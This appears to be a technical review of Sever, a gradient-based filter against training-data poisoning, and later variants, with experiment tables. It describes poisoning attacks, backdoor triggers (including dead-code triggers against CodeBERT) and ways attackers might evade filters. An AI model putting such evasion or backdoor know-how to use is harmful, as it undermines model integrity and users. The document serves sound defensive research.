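### Data, baselines and attacks

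The original tests covered ridge regression (least squares with a ridge penalty) and support vector machines (linear classification with hinge loss). For regression, the synthetic data had 5,000 training points with 500 independent, normally distributed features. The real data came from ChEMBL, a drug discovery database, and the task was to predict protein activity from 410 features, with 3,084 training points and 1,000 test points. For classification, the synthetic data again had 500 features. The real data were Enron emails with 5,116 features, 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing. Diakonikolas and colleagues planted outliers equal to 0.5% to 10% of the clean data.

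They compared Sever with six baselines:

- no defence at all;
- a filter that removes examples whose inputs lie far from the average input;
- a filter that removes examples with a large loss;
- a filter that removes examples with long gradients;
- a filter that removes examples whose gradients lie far from the average gradient;
- RANSAC, the random subsampling method.

The four baseline filters ran for as many rounds as Sever and removed as many points, so any difference in test error comes from how each method scores the examples. The last baseline is the most informative comparison because it uses the same centred gradients as Sever but scores them by length instead of by projection onto the top singular vector. The proof doesn't show which score works better at these dimensions. The reporting favoured RANSAC somewhat, because Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the lowest test error among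 its fits, and a real user would not know which fit that was.

All the filters removed a fixed fraction of the points per round, with four rounds for regression and two for classification.

In the regression tests, the planted points pushed the fit towards w = 0, a model that predicts zero for every input. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack so that these points also scored as ordinary under the baseline defenses. The attack did real damage only when the planted points made up at least about 2% of the synthetic data or 5% of the drug data.

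The classification attacks came from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Steinhardt also co-wrote the Sever paper. The attacker sees the clean training data and the test set and knows how the defender trains. The attacks put the planted points close together so that nearest-neighbour detectors do not flag them, and keep each point within the limits set by other detectors. With 3% planted points, the attacks raised the test error on the Enron data from 3% to 24% despite five common defences.

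One of those five defences also uses a singular value decomposition, but applies it to inputs instead of gradients. It assumes that clean inputs lie near a low-dimensional subspace and removes points far from that subspace, whereas Sever removes points whose gradients extend far along the top singular direction.

### Results on linear models

The table gives the main results. The classification figures for Sever are its worst over all the attacks tried.

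| Data and planted share | Error on clean data | Sever | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery, 10% (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |
| Synthetic classification, up to 3% | 5.8% | at most 9.05% | loss filter: over 30% at a share of 1.5% |
| Enron spam, 1% | 3% | at most 7.34% | 13.43–20.48% |
| Enron spam, 3% | 3% | at most 13.53% | higher than Sever |

On the drug data, the planted points raised Sever's error by 0.19 above the clean level, a modest improvement on the best baseline's increase of 0.28. The worst baseline's error rose by 1.10. Sever did substantially better than the baselines once planted points made up more than about 1.5% of the synthetic regression data and 5.5% of the drug data.

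Most of the baselines did worse on regression than no defence. They removed mostly clean points, which gave the remaining planted points more weight. On the drug data at 10% poisoning, planted points make up about 9% of the combined training set. If four rounds of filtering removed only clean points, that share would rise to about 11%. Diakonikolas and colleagues also plotted the scores after the first fit. The planted points lay in the tail of Sever's scores, but under the baseline filters they plotted, those points fell in the middle of the clean ones, where no cutoff could separate them.

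Each regression result is the median of three runs, with new planted points in every run. Diakonikolas and colleagues also tuned the attack to raise Sever's error as much as possible on the drug data, but the error stayed fairly small.

When only a small share of the data was poisoned, every method had a lower error on the drug data than ordinary training on the original data, probably because the original data contain a few outliers that all the methods removed. The figure of 1.23 is therefore not a true lower limit on the error, and filtering can help on this dataset even without an attacker.

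On the Enron data with 1% of the training set poisoned, Sever's worst result corresponds to 76 misclassified emails out of 1,035, while the baselines' worst results range from 139 to 212. A model trained on clean data misclassifies about 31. These gaps are too large to be explained by the small size of the test set. However, no single attack defeated all the baselines, and some simple filters did well against some attacks. Sever did reasonably well against all the attacks at this level of contamination, which is an advantage because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

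In the synthetic classification tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues generated 56 sets of attacks for each share of poisoned data. Against the attacks that most damaged the loss filter, Sever's error was close to the 5.8% measured without poisoning.

### Outliers hidden until a later round

The result for Enron at 3% is much worse than the others. An error of 13.53% means 140 misclassified emails, over four times as many as with clean data. Diakonikolas and colleagues had generated attacks with 96 different settings, and examined 48 attacks at this level to find the cause. Sever's error never exceeded 7% against 42 of them, but the other six did substantially more damage.

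In those six attacks, Sever could not detect some of the planted emails in the first round because the poisoned model classified them as the attacker had labelled them. Under hinge loss, such an email has zero gradient once y(w·x) exceeds 1. Many clean emails also have zero gradients for the same reason, so neither Sever nor a filter based on loss or gradient length can distinguish them from these planted emails.

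Suppose an attacker plants two groups of mislabelled emails, A and B, that pull the model in similar directions. While both are present, the model may give the emails in B a margin y(w·x) of 1.5. Their loss is zero, so deleting them alone would barely change the fit. The filter then removes group A. The model moves back towards the clean solution, and the margin of the emails in B falls to −0.5. Their loss is now 1.5, their gradients are as long as their input vectors, and they begin to distort the model themselves.

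The score plots from three successive rounds show that planted emails hidden in one round can have large scores in a later one. In the first round, some planted emails have extremely large scores and others are hidden. After the first removal, some of the hidden ones have large scores, and by the third round almost all the remaining planted emails do. The experiments initially stopped after two rounds, before the filter could remove this last group. Diakonikolas and colleagues then ran a third round against the six attacks, and the error fell to at most 7.4% for all of them. The fraction of emails removed per round is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so using three rounds required another training run but removed about the same number of emails in total.

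This failure comes from fixing the number of rounds, which the version of Sever in the theorem does not do. Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the third round after seeing the test errors, and a user without clean test data could not do the same. The result also does not show that three rounds are always enough, since an attacker who expected three might be able to prepare outliers that emerge only in the fourth.

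### How far the results carry over

The main weakness of the classification tests is that the attacks were not designed to beat Sever. Koh and colleagues built the attacks to evade other defences, and Diakonikolas and colleagues then looked for the settings that hurt Sever most. An attacker who optimised the planted points against Sever might do more damage. The regression tests come closer to such an attack, but in them Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned only a few settings of one type of attack.

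The filters also used the true value of ε, the share of points the attacker planted. In regression, they removed about twice as many points as the attacker planted, so a user who guessed half the true share could still remove nearly all the planted points if the filter ranked them first. Classification left almost no room for a low guess, and if all the planted emails are in the smaller class, a low guess is certain to miss some.

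Diakonikolas and colleagues also had the advantage of choosing the strength of the regularisation penalty using uncorrupted data. A real user would have to choose it from data that may be poisoned. This choice affects security. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make a classifier more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit the small fraction of poisoned points.

In the classification tests, Sever and the baselines all filtered each class separately. This makes the comparison fair, but the results are weak evidence of how well Sever works without this step. In all the tests, the attacker could add points but not delete clean ones, although the theory covers both. This is realistic for many attacks, such as those that use fake accounts, where the attacker can't access other people's data.

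All the models in the experiments were linear. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe Sever as suitable for neural networks, but they did not test it on one. They published their code, the datasets and a collection of the attacks, so others can rerun the comparisons or try a new filter on the same poisoned points.

### Tests on neural networks

A limited search found three later tests of Sever itself, the newest from 2023. Two are not fully independent, because they come from a group that includes Kamath, one of Sever's authors. However, the group was trying to demonstrate new attacks, so it had little reason to favour the defence.

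In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) attacked three models trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The planted images made up 3% of the training data, and each kept its correct label. Each filter in the comparison below removes 3% of the training points. The influence filter removes those with the largest estimated effect on the model.

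| Model | Accuracy lost, no defence | Loss filter | Influence filter | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 points | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Sever did best on all three models. It recovered 24% of the lost accuracy for logistic regression but only 12% for each of the two networks. For the convolutional network, that meant classifying 13 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. Lu and colleagues say that Sever significantly reduced the attack's effectiveness, which is a generous description of these results.

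The same researchers developed a stronger attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The attack starts from a damaging set of parameters and adjusts the planted images until their gradients cancel the clean gradient at those parameters. Training on the combined data then tends to settle nearby. Sever is meant to detect this cancellation, so the attack is a particularly relevant test.

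The table shows the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points. In the clipped version of the attack, the planted images contain only pixel values within the range of the clean data. The unclipped version is less realistic, because a simple range check could catch its images.

| Model | Planted, relative to clean data | Unclipped, no defence | Unclipped, Sever | Clipped, no defence | Clipped, Sever |
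|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Three-layer network | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Three-layer network | 10% | 9.77 | 7.66 | 5.10 | 4.46 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |

Against unclipped images at 3% poisoning, Sever recovered between 42% and 47% of the lost accuracy. At 10% poisoning it recovered at most 22%, and only 6% for logistic regression. Clipping the images made the attack weaker but harder to filter, and Sever then recovered at most about 30% of the lost accuracy at 3% poisoning and 13% at 10%. Even with Sever, the clipped attack at 3% poisoning lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 4.36 points, about four times as much as the 2022 attack did without any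 defence.

The weaker results at 10% fit the earlier calculation of added variance, in which a larger planted group can produce the same shift while standing out less.

Both papers seem to have tested a weak form of Sever. They describe a filter that removes as many points as the attacker planted, apparently in a single pass, so every clean point it removes leaves a planted one in the data. In the original regression tests, Sever removed twice as many points and refitted the model after each round. Filtering in several rounds, separately for each of the ten digits, might therefore work better. On the other hand, neither attack was designed to evade Sever. Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could evade it by adding an explicit constraint on the singular value of the gradients.

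### A test by a separate team

The third test comes from *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), which shares no authors with the Sever paper. The attacks add mislabeled images that resemble one subgroup of the data, so that a model fails on that subgroup while its overall accuracy barely changes.

The task was to classify gender from photographs of faces, with 7,000 training images. The team trained only the last layer of VGG-16, a large image network already trained on other photographs. This makes the model a linear classifier on fixed features, so the test is closer to the original experiments than to training a whole network. Sever's input included the exact number of planted images, and it could run for up to five rounds. The team compared it with TRIM, a filter that repeatedly retrains on the examples with the lowest loss.

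The damage is the increase in the targeted subgroup's error rate. The table shows the average damage over the four subgroups reported for each attack size.

| Planted images per real image in the subgroup | No defence | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 points | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* describes both defences as inconsistent. The most damaging attack increased error by 48 points without Sever and 17 points with it, but in another case the increase was 12 points without Sever and 13 with it. Sever reduced the damage in 11 of the 12 cases, and on average it removed about half the damage. The subgroups probably have only a few dozen test images each, so a difference of a few points in a single case may be due to chance.

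Sever did no better overall than TRIM on mislabelled faces, although a loss filter did badly in the original Sever tests. The difference in attacks probably explains this. Diakonikolas and colleagues planted points designed to have a low loss, whereas mislabelled faces often have a high loss, so a loss filter can detect many of them.

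## Which later methods use the same filter, and what do they change?

Later methods keep the core of Sever's filter but change when it runs, which vectors it scores, or how it treats the suspicious examples.

### Filtering at every descent step

Sever filters after each complete fit, while the more direct method in an appendix to the Sever paper estimates the gradient robustly before every descent step. In 2018, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues published a method of this kind in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, which Gao and colleagues describe as focused on regression.

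Both approaches reach a point where the gradient of the clean loss has size of order σ√ε, but filtering at every step takes more computation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the analysis by Gao and colleagues calls for about 100 descent steps when σ = 1, ε = 1%, the allowed region has diameter 10, and the gradient of the clean loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Each step requires computing the gradient of every example and at least one top singular vector. Sever needed only four rounds of filtering in its regression experiments, and an exact least-squares solver can compute each fit directly.

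In return, removals are temporary, so the good set can differ from one parameter value to another. Diakonikolas and colleagues stated the result for this method but did not work out how many examples it needs or what excess loss it achieves; Gao and colleagues worked out both.

### Estimating gradients on a grid

At any parameter value fixed in advance, a robust mean estimator is very likely to estimate the clean gradient to within order σ(√ε + √(d/n)). But the adversary can influence which values gradient descent visits, so the estimate has to be accurate at all of the infinitely many values that training might reach.

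Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating gradients only at the points of a fine grid. Let β be the most that the gradient of the clean loss can change per unit of distance. Each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Round the current parameters w to the nearest grid point w′, using a grid spacing of σ√(ε/d)/β.
2. Compute every example's gradient at w′ and estimate the clean gradient with a filter.
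3. Move from w, not from w′, in the direction opposite to the estimate. If this leads outside the allowed region, return to its nearest point.

After the last step, the algorithm returns the average of all the parameter values it has visited.

Rounding w to a grid point does little harm. The grid point lies within σ√ε/β of w, so the clean gradients at the two points differ by at most σ√ε, which is no worse than the filter's own error. This argument requires only the clean loss to be smooth, so individual losses may have kinks or be arbitrarily steep.

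With β = σ = 1, ε = 1% and d = 400, the grid spacing is 0.005, so a region 10 units wide contains up to 2,000 grid points along each axis, or about 10¹³²⁰ in total. The algorithm doesn't need to store them, because rounding takes one operation per coordinate. The proof requires the estimator to succeed at all of them at once, but the number of examples needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. The natural logarithm is about 3,000 here, or 7.6 per dimension. The sampling error therefore stays of order σ√(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

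A short calculation turns accurate gradients into a low excess loss. For a convex loss,

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) ≤ ∇f̄(w) · (w − w*).

If the estimated gradient is off by at most B, using it in place of ∇f̄(w) changes the right-hand side by at most B·D, where D is the diameter of the region. The rest is the usual error of gradient descent, which is of order βD²/T after T steps. With enough steps, the excess loss is of order

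D(σ√ε + σ√(d/n)),

up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound that Gao and colleagues prove for any algorithm.

Sever's bound for convex losses is also of order Dσ√ε, so the new algorithm does not reduce the damage from planted examples. But it needs only about d/ε examples to reach this error, and it also has a guarantee for smaller datasets. The drug discovery dataset is too small for Sever's theorem, but the new bound still applies. With ε = 10%, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its contamination term is 0.32Dσ and its sampling term is 0.36Dσ.

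The filter inside the algorithm is a variant of the reweighting filter. In each round, it lowers the weights of only the highest-scoring examples, which together hold a share ε of the weight. It stops when the total weight falls below 1 − 2ε, so it discards about 2ε of the data at every step even if there are no outliers. The stopping rule doesn't depend on σ, but the grid spacing does, and Gao and colleagues show that an estimate of σ from an initial run of the filter is good enough.

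| | Sever | Grid method |
|---|---|---|
| When it filters | after each complete fit | at every descent step |
| Examples it removes | stay out | return at the next step |
| Good set | the same for all parameters | may differ between grid points |
| What the filter needs to know | σ | ε |
| Must individual losses be smooth? | yes, in the general theorem | no |
| Nonconvex losses | covered | not covered |

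Gao and colleagues also analyse the version without the grid, which estimates gradients directly at w. It achieves the same rate with about d/ε examples if there are finite limits on how much individual losses deviate from the clean loss and how sharply those deviations bend. The grid therefore matters only when these limits don't exist. The number of examples needed depends on the limits only through logarithms, whereas in Sever's analysis it is multiplied by L², the square of the limit on gradient length.

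If the clean loss has kinks, the algorithm first smooths it by replacing each example's loss f_i(w) with f_i(w + u_i), where u_i is a random vector drawn separately for each example. Averaging over these shifts rounds off the kinks. If the shifts are uniform between −s and s, for example, |w| becomes (w² + s²)/(2s) near zero. The shifts also make the gradients vary more, which raises the bound on their variance from σ² to σ² + 4M², where M is the steepest slope of the clean loss. The excess loss is then of order D(σ + M)(√ε + √(d/n)).

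Gao and colleagues report no experiments, so it isn't known whether the grid method beats Sever on real data.

### Equations that are not gradients

Many estimation problems in economics have no loss to minimise. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an extra year of education raises wages. Ability may affect both, so a regression of wages on education gives a misleading answer. An instrument is a variable that affects education but influences wages in no other way. Living near a college is a common choice. With instrument z, education x and wage y, the true effect w* satisfies

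E[z(y − w*x)] = 0.

The quantity g_i(w) = z_i(y_i − w·x_i) is called a moment, and the generalized method of moments fits w by bringing the average moment close to zero. If z equals x, the moment is the negative gradient of the squared loss and Sever applies directly. With several inputs and separate instruments, the moment is generally not the gradient of any loss.

Rohatgi and Syrgkanis therefore minimise the squared length of the average moment and alternate this with filtering. This creates a new weakness. In Sever, a stationary point is by definition a place where the average gradient is near zero. Here the stationary condition is

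Jᵀu = 0,

where u is the average moment and J is the average of the moments' derivatives with respect to w. The condition holds when u is zero, but it also holds when J cancels u. An adversary can arrange the second case.

An example with a single input shows how. Suppose z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, x is z plus noise of variance 1, and y is x plus an error that is positively correlated with the noise. The true effect is w* = 1, and the average clean moment is 1 − w. The adversary now replaces 1% of the examples with z = 1, x = −99 and y = 0. Each planted moment is 99w, so the overall average is

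0.99(1 − w) + 0.01 · 99w = 0.99

for every w. The average moment no longer depends on w, so every w is a stationary point, and an optimiser that starts at w = 0 stays there. At w = 0 the planted moments are all zero. They lie only 0.99 from the average, while the clean moments have a standard deviation above 1. A filter on the moments would find nothing wrong and accept an estimate of zero effect.

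The attack can be detected from the derivatives of the moments, −z_i·x_i, which average −1 for clean examples and equal 99 for planted ones. The planted examples raise the variance of these derivatives from 1 to about 100.

Rohatgi and Syrgkanis add a filter for this purpose. After each fit, they multiply every example's derivative by the average moment u and filter the resulting vectors. If the filter removes anything, they fit again. Otherwise, they apply the usual filter to the moments. Once neither filter removes anything, the average derivative along u must be close to its clean value. The method also requires that the clean derivatives not cancel a nonzero moment, because otherwise the data could not determine w* even without an attack. Under that condition, a stationary point must have a small average moment.

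Running the method repeatedly on smaller regions, as in Sever, reduces the distance to w* to order √ε, where ε is the share of outliers. Even in the most favourable case, the constants in the proof require ε to be below about one in 93 million, but the method tolerated far more outliers in experiments.

In one experiment, Rohatgi and Syrgkanis used 3,010 records from economist David Card's study of education and wages. They changed a share of the wages so that education appeared to lower wages under the standard estimate. Their method still found roughly the right positive effect with up to about 15% of the records changed. Above that level, its estimates became unstable because it removed some outliers but left others with very large values. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis suggest discarding extremely long vectors before filtering, which would combine the filter with the length rule that fails on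 its own.

On the original records, the robust estimate was close to the standard one. This suggests that Card's result was not due to a few unusual people, and it shows that such filters can be useful even when there is no attacker.

### Regression inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards it collects over many episodes of trial and error. An attacker who controls some episodes, for example by posing as users of a chatbot, can falsify the rewards and what happens after each action. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses Sever to limit the effect of these episodes.

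Zhang and colleagues start from natural policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. In each iteration, the agent runs a batch of episodes and estimates the long-run reward of the actions it took. A linear regression then predicts these rewards from features of the situation and the action. The policy's parameters change by the regression coefficients times a step size. Their method, filtered policy gradient, replaces the ordinary regression with Sever.

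Each iteration uses new episodes, so each removal by Sever applies to only one regression. The filter also doesn't need to know the share of bad data in a batch. That helps here because the share is unknown, since an attacker who controls 1% of all episodes can leave most batches alone and corrupt a large part of a few. If the attacker controls a share ε of all episodes and Sever tolerates a share c of bad data in a batch, at most ε/c of the equal-sized batches can exceed c. Limiting the length of the regression's coefficient vector bounds the harm from those batches.

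Zhang and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected reward is within order ε^(1/4) of the best possible. Their assumptions allow some combinations of features to hardly vary, so Sever guarantees only the weaker of its two regression rates, a mean squared prediction error of order √ε. The loss in reward is proportional to the square root of that error, which gives ε^(1/4).

Without the filter, a single enormous reward can ruin the regression. But if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, ordinary natural policy gradient has a guarantee of order √ε, which is tighter than the ε^(1/4) bound proven with the filter. At ε = 1%, these are 0.10 and 0.32, ignoring constants. No algorithm can guarantee a loss of smaller order than ε. Zhang and colleagues leave open which rate is the best possible for unbounded rewards.

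Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-control tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, using neural networks instead of the theory's linear policies. The attacker corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a constant, which they tuned between 1 and 64 to do the most damage. TRPO, a standard algorithm closely related to natural policy gradient, failed on every task. With the multiplier at 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards. The filtered version performed about as well as TRPO does without an attack.

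The result is encouraging, but the attack was crude. It multiplied rewards, which makes the planted data easier to detect, and the filter caught a larger share of it as the multiplier grew. The tests don't include an attacker who chooses rewards to keep outlier scores low. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, multipliers up to 4 did little harm even to TRPO.

### Scoring learned representations

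A backdoor attack adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a coloured pixel in a fixed position, and a false label. The trained network works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the filter to the network's representations, the lists of numbers that a chosen layer computes for each input, instead of its gradients.

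Their method trains the network once, then filters each class separately. It scores examples as Sever does, but uses representations instead of gradients. It removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of planted examples the user expects. After this single round of filtering, it trains a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

Tran and colleagues also tried existing methods for robust training, citing Sever among them, and found that they didn't reliably detect the planted examples. They give no details, but a possible reason is that a network that has learned the backdoor fits the planted examples well, so their loss gradients are close to zero. Their representations don't shrink in this way. The trigger determines the label, so training encourages the network to represent it strongly, which separates planted images from clean ones with the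 same label. The same filter found no usable signal in raw pixels, where clean images vary a great deal.

The experiments used a standard residual network and CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The table shows four of the attacks. "Success" is how often the network assigned the attacker's label to test images with the trigger.

| Attacker's label | Images planted | Left after filtering | Success before | Success after retraining | Rate for a clean network |
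|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 0 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. In the first attack, the filter missed 57 planted images, but these were too few to reinstall the backdoor.

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works if the average representations of the clean and planted images differ by at least √(6/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the planted share of the class. For 500 planted images among 5,000 clean ones, this is about 8 standard deviations. Their published measurements for two attacks suggest distances of only about 4 and 6 standard deviations, so the filter can work at distances well below what the proof requires.

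They also tested whether more variation among clean images would hide the attack, by merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets. With cars planted among the pets, the filter removed every planted image in all eight runs. This is a mild test, though, because a class in real data may contain many more kinds of image.

### Spectral signatures on models of code

Results on programming code have been less consistent. An attacker might insert dead code, which never affects what the program does, and pair it with a chosen output. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) attacked CodeBERT, a language model for code, that was trained to summarise what a function does. They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code, code generated at random from a grammar, and changes adapted to each function. The planted examples made up 1%, 5%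 or 10% of the training data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time for all nine combinations of trigger and percentage.

Le and colleagues varied three settings of the filter. They used between 1 and 50 singular vectors to score examples, took representations from two models, and removed 10% or 15% of the data. Testing all 28 combinations against the nine attacks took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors.

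The settings used in earlier work were not the best ones in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In those scenarios, the best settings reduced the attack's success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. For the grammar-based trigger at 5%, the attack succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with the best ones.

The filter achieves these improvements when its settings suit the attack, but a defender can't easily choose such settings in advance. No single combination was best everywhere, but Le and colleagues found that the best settings followed different patterns at low and high planted shares. They propose ways to tell these cases apart and to compare settings without retraining.

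They also found that the share of planted examples removed, which earlier studies used to choose settings, is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survives. Their attack results suggest a reason, since a 1% share of planted examples was enough for complete success. If planted examples make up 5% of the data, a filter can remove three quarters of them and still leave more than 1%. In the image experiments, by contrast, several attacks failed even with dozens of planted images left. A defender of a code model may therefore need to find almost all of the planted examples.

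### Soft weights instead of removal

The filter either keeps or removes each example, based on one direction at a time. *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (Zhang and Singer, 2026) instead gives every example a weight and considers many directions together. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so at least (1 − ε)n examples must have a positive weight. This prevents the method from relying on a small part of the data.

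The aim is to weight the gradients so that their variance is small in every direction. This is hard to do directly because changing the weights also moves the weighted average from which the variance is measured. Zhang and Singer therefore fix a centre first, initially the geometric median. The average squared distance from a fixed centre along any direction is a weighted sum, so finding the best weights becomes a convex problem.

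They solve it as a game between a mixture of directions and the list of example weights. The mixture puts more emphasis on directions along which the weighted gradients have extended far from the centre in the rounds so far. In each round, the method reduces each example's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the centre along the current mixture, then adjusts the weights so that they again respect the cap and sum to 1. Standard results from online learning show that the weights, averaged over enough rounds, are close to the best possible for that centre. The method then moves the centre to the weighted average of the gradients and repeats the game.

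The regret-based filter of Hopkins and colleagues also treats outlier scores as losses for the example weights. Zhang and Singer's method uses a mixture of directions, so it can act on outliers in several perpendicular directions in one round. But the mixture is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, so the method as described suits models with few parameters.

### Why the limit is one third

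Each new centre is closer to the clean mean than the last, provided that ε is below 1/3 and the centre is still far away. Because of the cap, planted examples can hold at most ε/(1 − ε) of the weight, which leaves at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) for clean ones. The ratio between these is ε/(1 − 2ε). By the same calculation that links a shift in the mean to added variance, the planted examples can then move the weighted average by at most

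√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) · √(top variance).

Now suppose the current centre is at distance e from the clean mean. Ignoring sampling error, spreading the weight evenly over the clean examples gives an average squared distance from the centre of at most σ² + e² in any direction. The weights from the game do about as well, so the planted examples can contribute at most α(σ + e) to the next error, where

α = √(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

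The full result has the form

new error ≤ α · old error + R,

where R collects the terms that do not shrink, including sampling error and the effect of giving some clean examples less weight than others. The factor α is below 1 exactly when ε < 1/3. The error then shrinks geometrically towards R/(1 − α).

If the gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, the part of R from reweighting clean examples is also of order σ√ε. The table gives the resulting bound on the final error, ignoring sampling error and inaccuracies in the game.

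| ε | Contraction factor α | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.24σ |
| 10% | 0.35 | 1.3σ |
| 20% | 0.58 | 3.7σ |
| 30% | 0.87 | 21σ |

At ε = 1%, Sever's proof gives a bound of 0.68σ if we leave out its allowance for sampling error, so the guarantee for soft weights is almost three times tighter. The soft-weight guarantee also holds at contamination levels far above the 3% that Sever's proof covers as written, although it becomes too weak to be useful as ε approaches one third. However, the user has to supply ε, and the stopping rule also needs a limit on the clean variance.

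### Tests of the soft weights

The main test used 600 artificial gradients in 10 dimensions. The clean ones came from a normal distribution whose largest variance in any direction was 1. The outliers formed a tight group at distance 8 from the clean mean, along the direction in which the clean gradients varied least. Zhang and Singer increased the share of outliers from 0 to 40% and repeated each setting 50 times.

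The weighted average was almost identical to the average of the clean gradients alone. Their errors never differed by more than 0.00008, and the outliers never held more than 0.022% of the weight. The method worked even with 40% outliers, which is above the theoretical limit. The error of the ordinary average grew by about 0.08 for each percentage point of outliers.

Zhang and Singer acknowledge that this was an easy case. The clean gradients had a standard deviation of about 0.37 along the direction of the attack, so the outliers were more than 20 standard deviations away. Outliers two or three standard deviations away would be a better test of whether soft weights improve on removal.

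A second test showed what happens when the user gets ε wrong. The true share of outliers was 10%.

| Assumed share | Error of the weighted average | Weight left on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.420 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0.086 | below 0.01% |
| 12% to 20% | 0.086 to 0.089 | not stated |

The cap explains the result at 5%. If no example can have more than 1/(0.95n) of the weight, the clean 90% of the data can have at most 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. The outliers must receive the other 5.3%, which moves the average by 0.42 when they are at distance 8. Overestimating ε is safer in this test, but it could discard useful information when the data contains valuable rare examples.

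Zhang and Singer designed the weights for the generalized method of moments, the same framework that Rohatgi and Syrgkanis study. They apply the weights to the gradients of the squared moment objective and recompute them every few optimisation steps, which is more often than Sever filters but less often than filtering at every step. Each group of equations needs only one set of scores because the data enter these equations only by subtraction. Planted examples therefore can't alter the derivatives with respect to the parameters, which rules out the attack that made the extra filter necessary for instruments.

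As a full application, they estimated a mixture of two bell curves in five dimensions from 1,000 points. With planted outliers, the relative error in the two centres was 1.52 for the ordinary moment method and 0.52 with soft weights, compared with 0.05 on clean data. For the covariances, soft weights reduced the error from 38.5 to 2.5, compared with 0.2 on clean data. This is a large improvement, but an error 2.5 times the size of the true covariance means the method still failed to recover it. These figures are averages over only five runs.

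They also compared the method with expectation–maximisation, the usual way to fit such mixtures. Soft weights gave clearly lower errors when the outliers filled a box away from most of the data. The difference was less clear when the outliers followed a broad bell curve, even though expectation–maximisation has no protection against outliers.

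## Can the filter be run on large models?

The filter takes little computation compared with training, but it needs a lot of memory, because the matrix G has one entry per parameter for each training example. For a model with a billion parameters and a dataset of a million examples, G would take up 4 petabytes at 4 bytes per entry.

| Object | Size |
|---|---|
| Covariance matrix of the gradients (d × d) | 4 exabytes |
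| Centred gradient matrix G (n × d) | 4 petabytes |
| G after random projection to 1,000 dimensions | 4 gigabytes |
| One vector with an entry per parameter | 4 gigabytes |
| One outlier score per example | 4 megabytes |

The power method doesn't require forming the covariance matrix. Each step multiplies a vector by G and another by the transpose of G, and each product takes nd multiplications, or 10¹⁵ here. Counting additions, a step takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if each example has 1,000 tokens, one pass over the data takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A hundred steps of the power method would take less than a tenth as many operations as the pass that produces the gradients.

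### Recomputing gradients instead of storing them

Software can compute both products without storing G. Entry i of G times a vector u is the slope of example i's loss in the direction u, minus the average slope. Multiplying that result by the transpose of G gives the gradient of a weighted sum of the losses, which any training program can compute. This reduces the memory needed to a few vectors of 4 gigabytes each. *The Noisy Power Method* (2013) proves that the method still converges with inexact products if the errors are small relative to the gap between the singular values it has to separate.

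The filter is slower this way because each step now takes about two passes over the data. If an attack makes the top variance five times as large as any other, about eight steps, or 16 passes, are enough. When the leading variances are close together, the general bound of order (log d)/δ steps gives roughly 200 steps to find a direction with 90% of the top variance, or 400 passes for one round of filtering. Sixteen passes may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning dataset, but developers often train large language models on most of their data only once.

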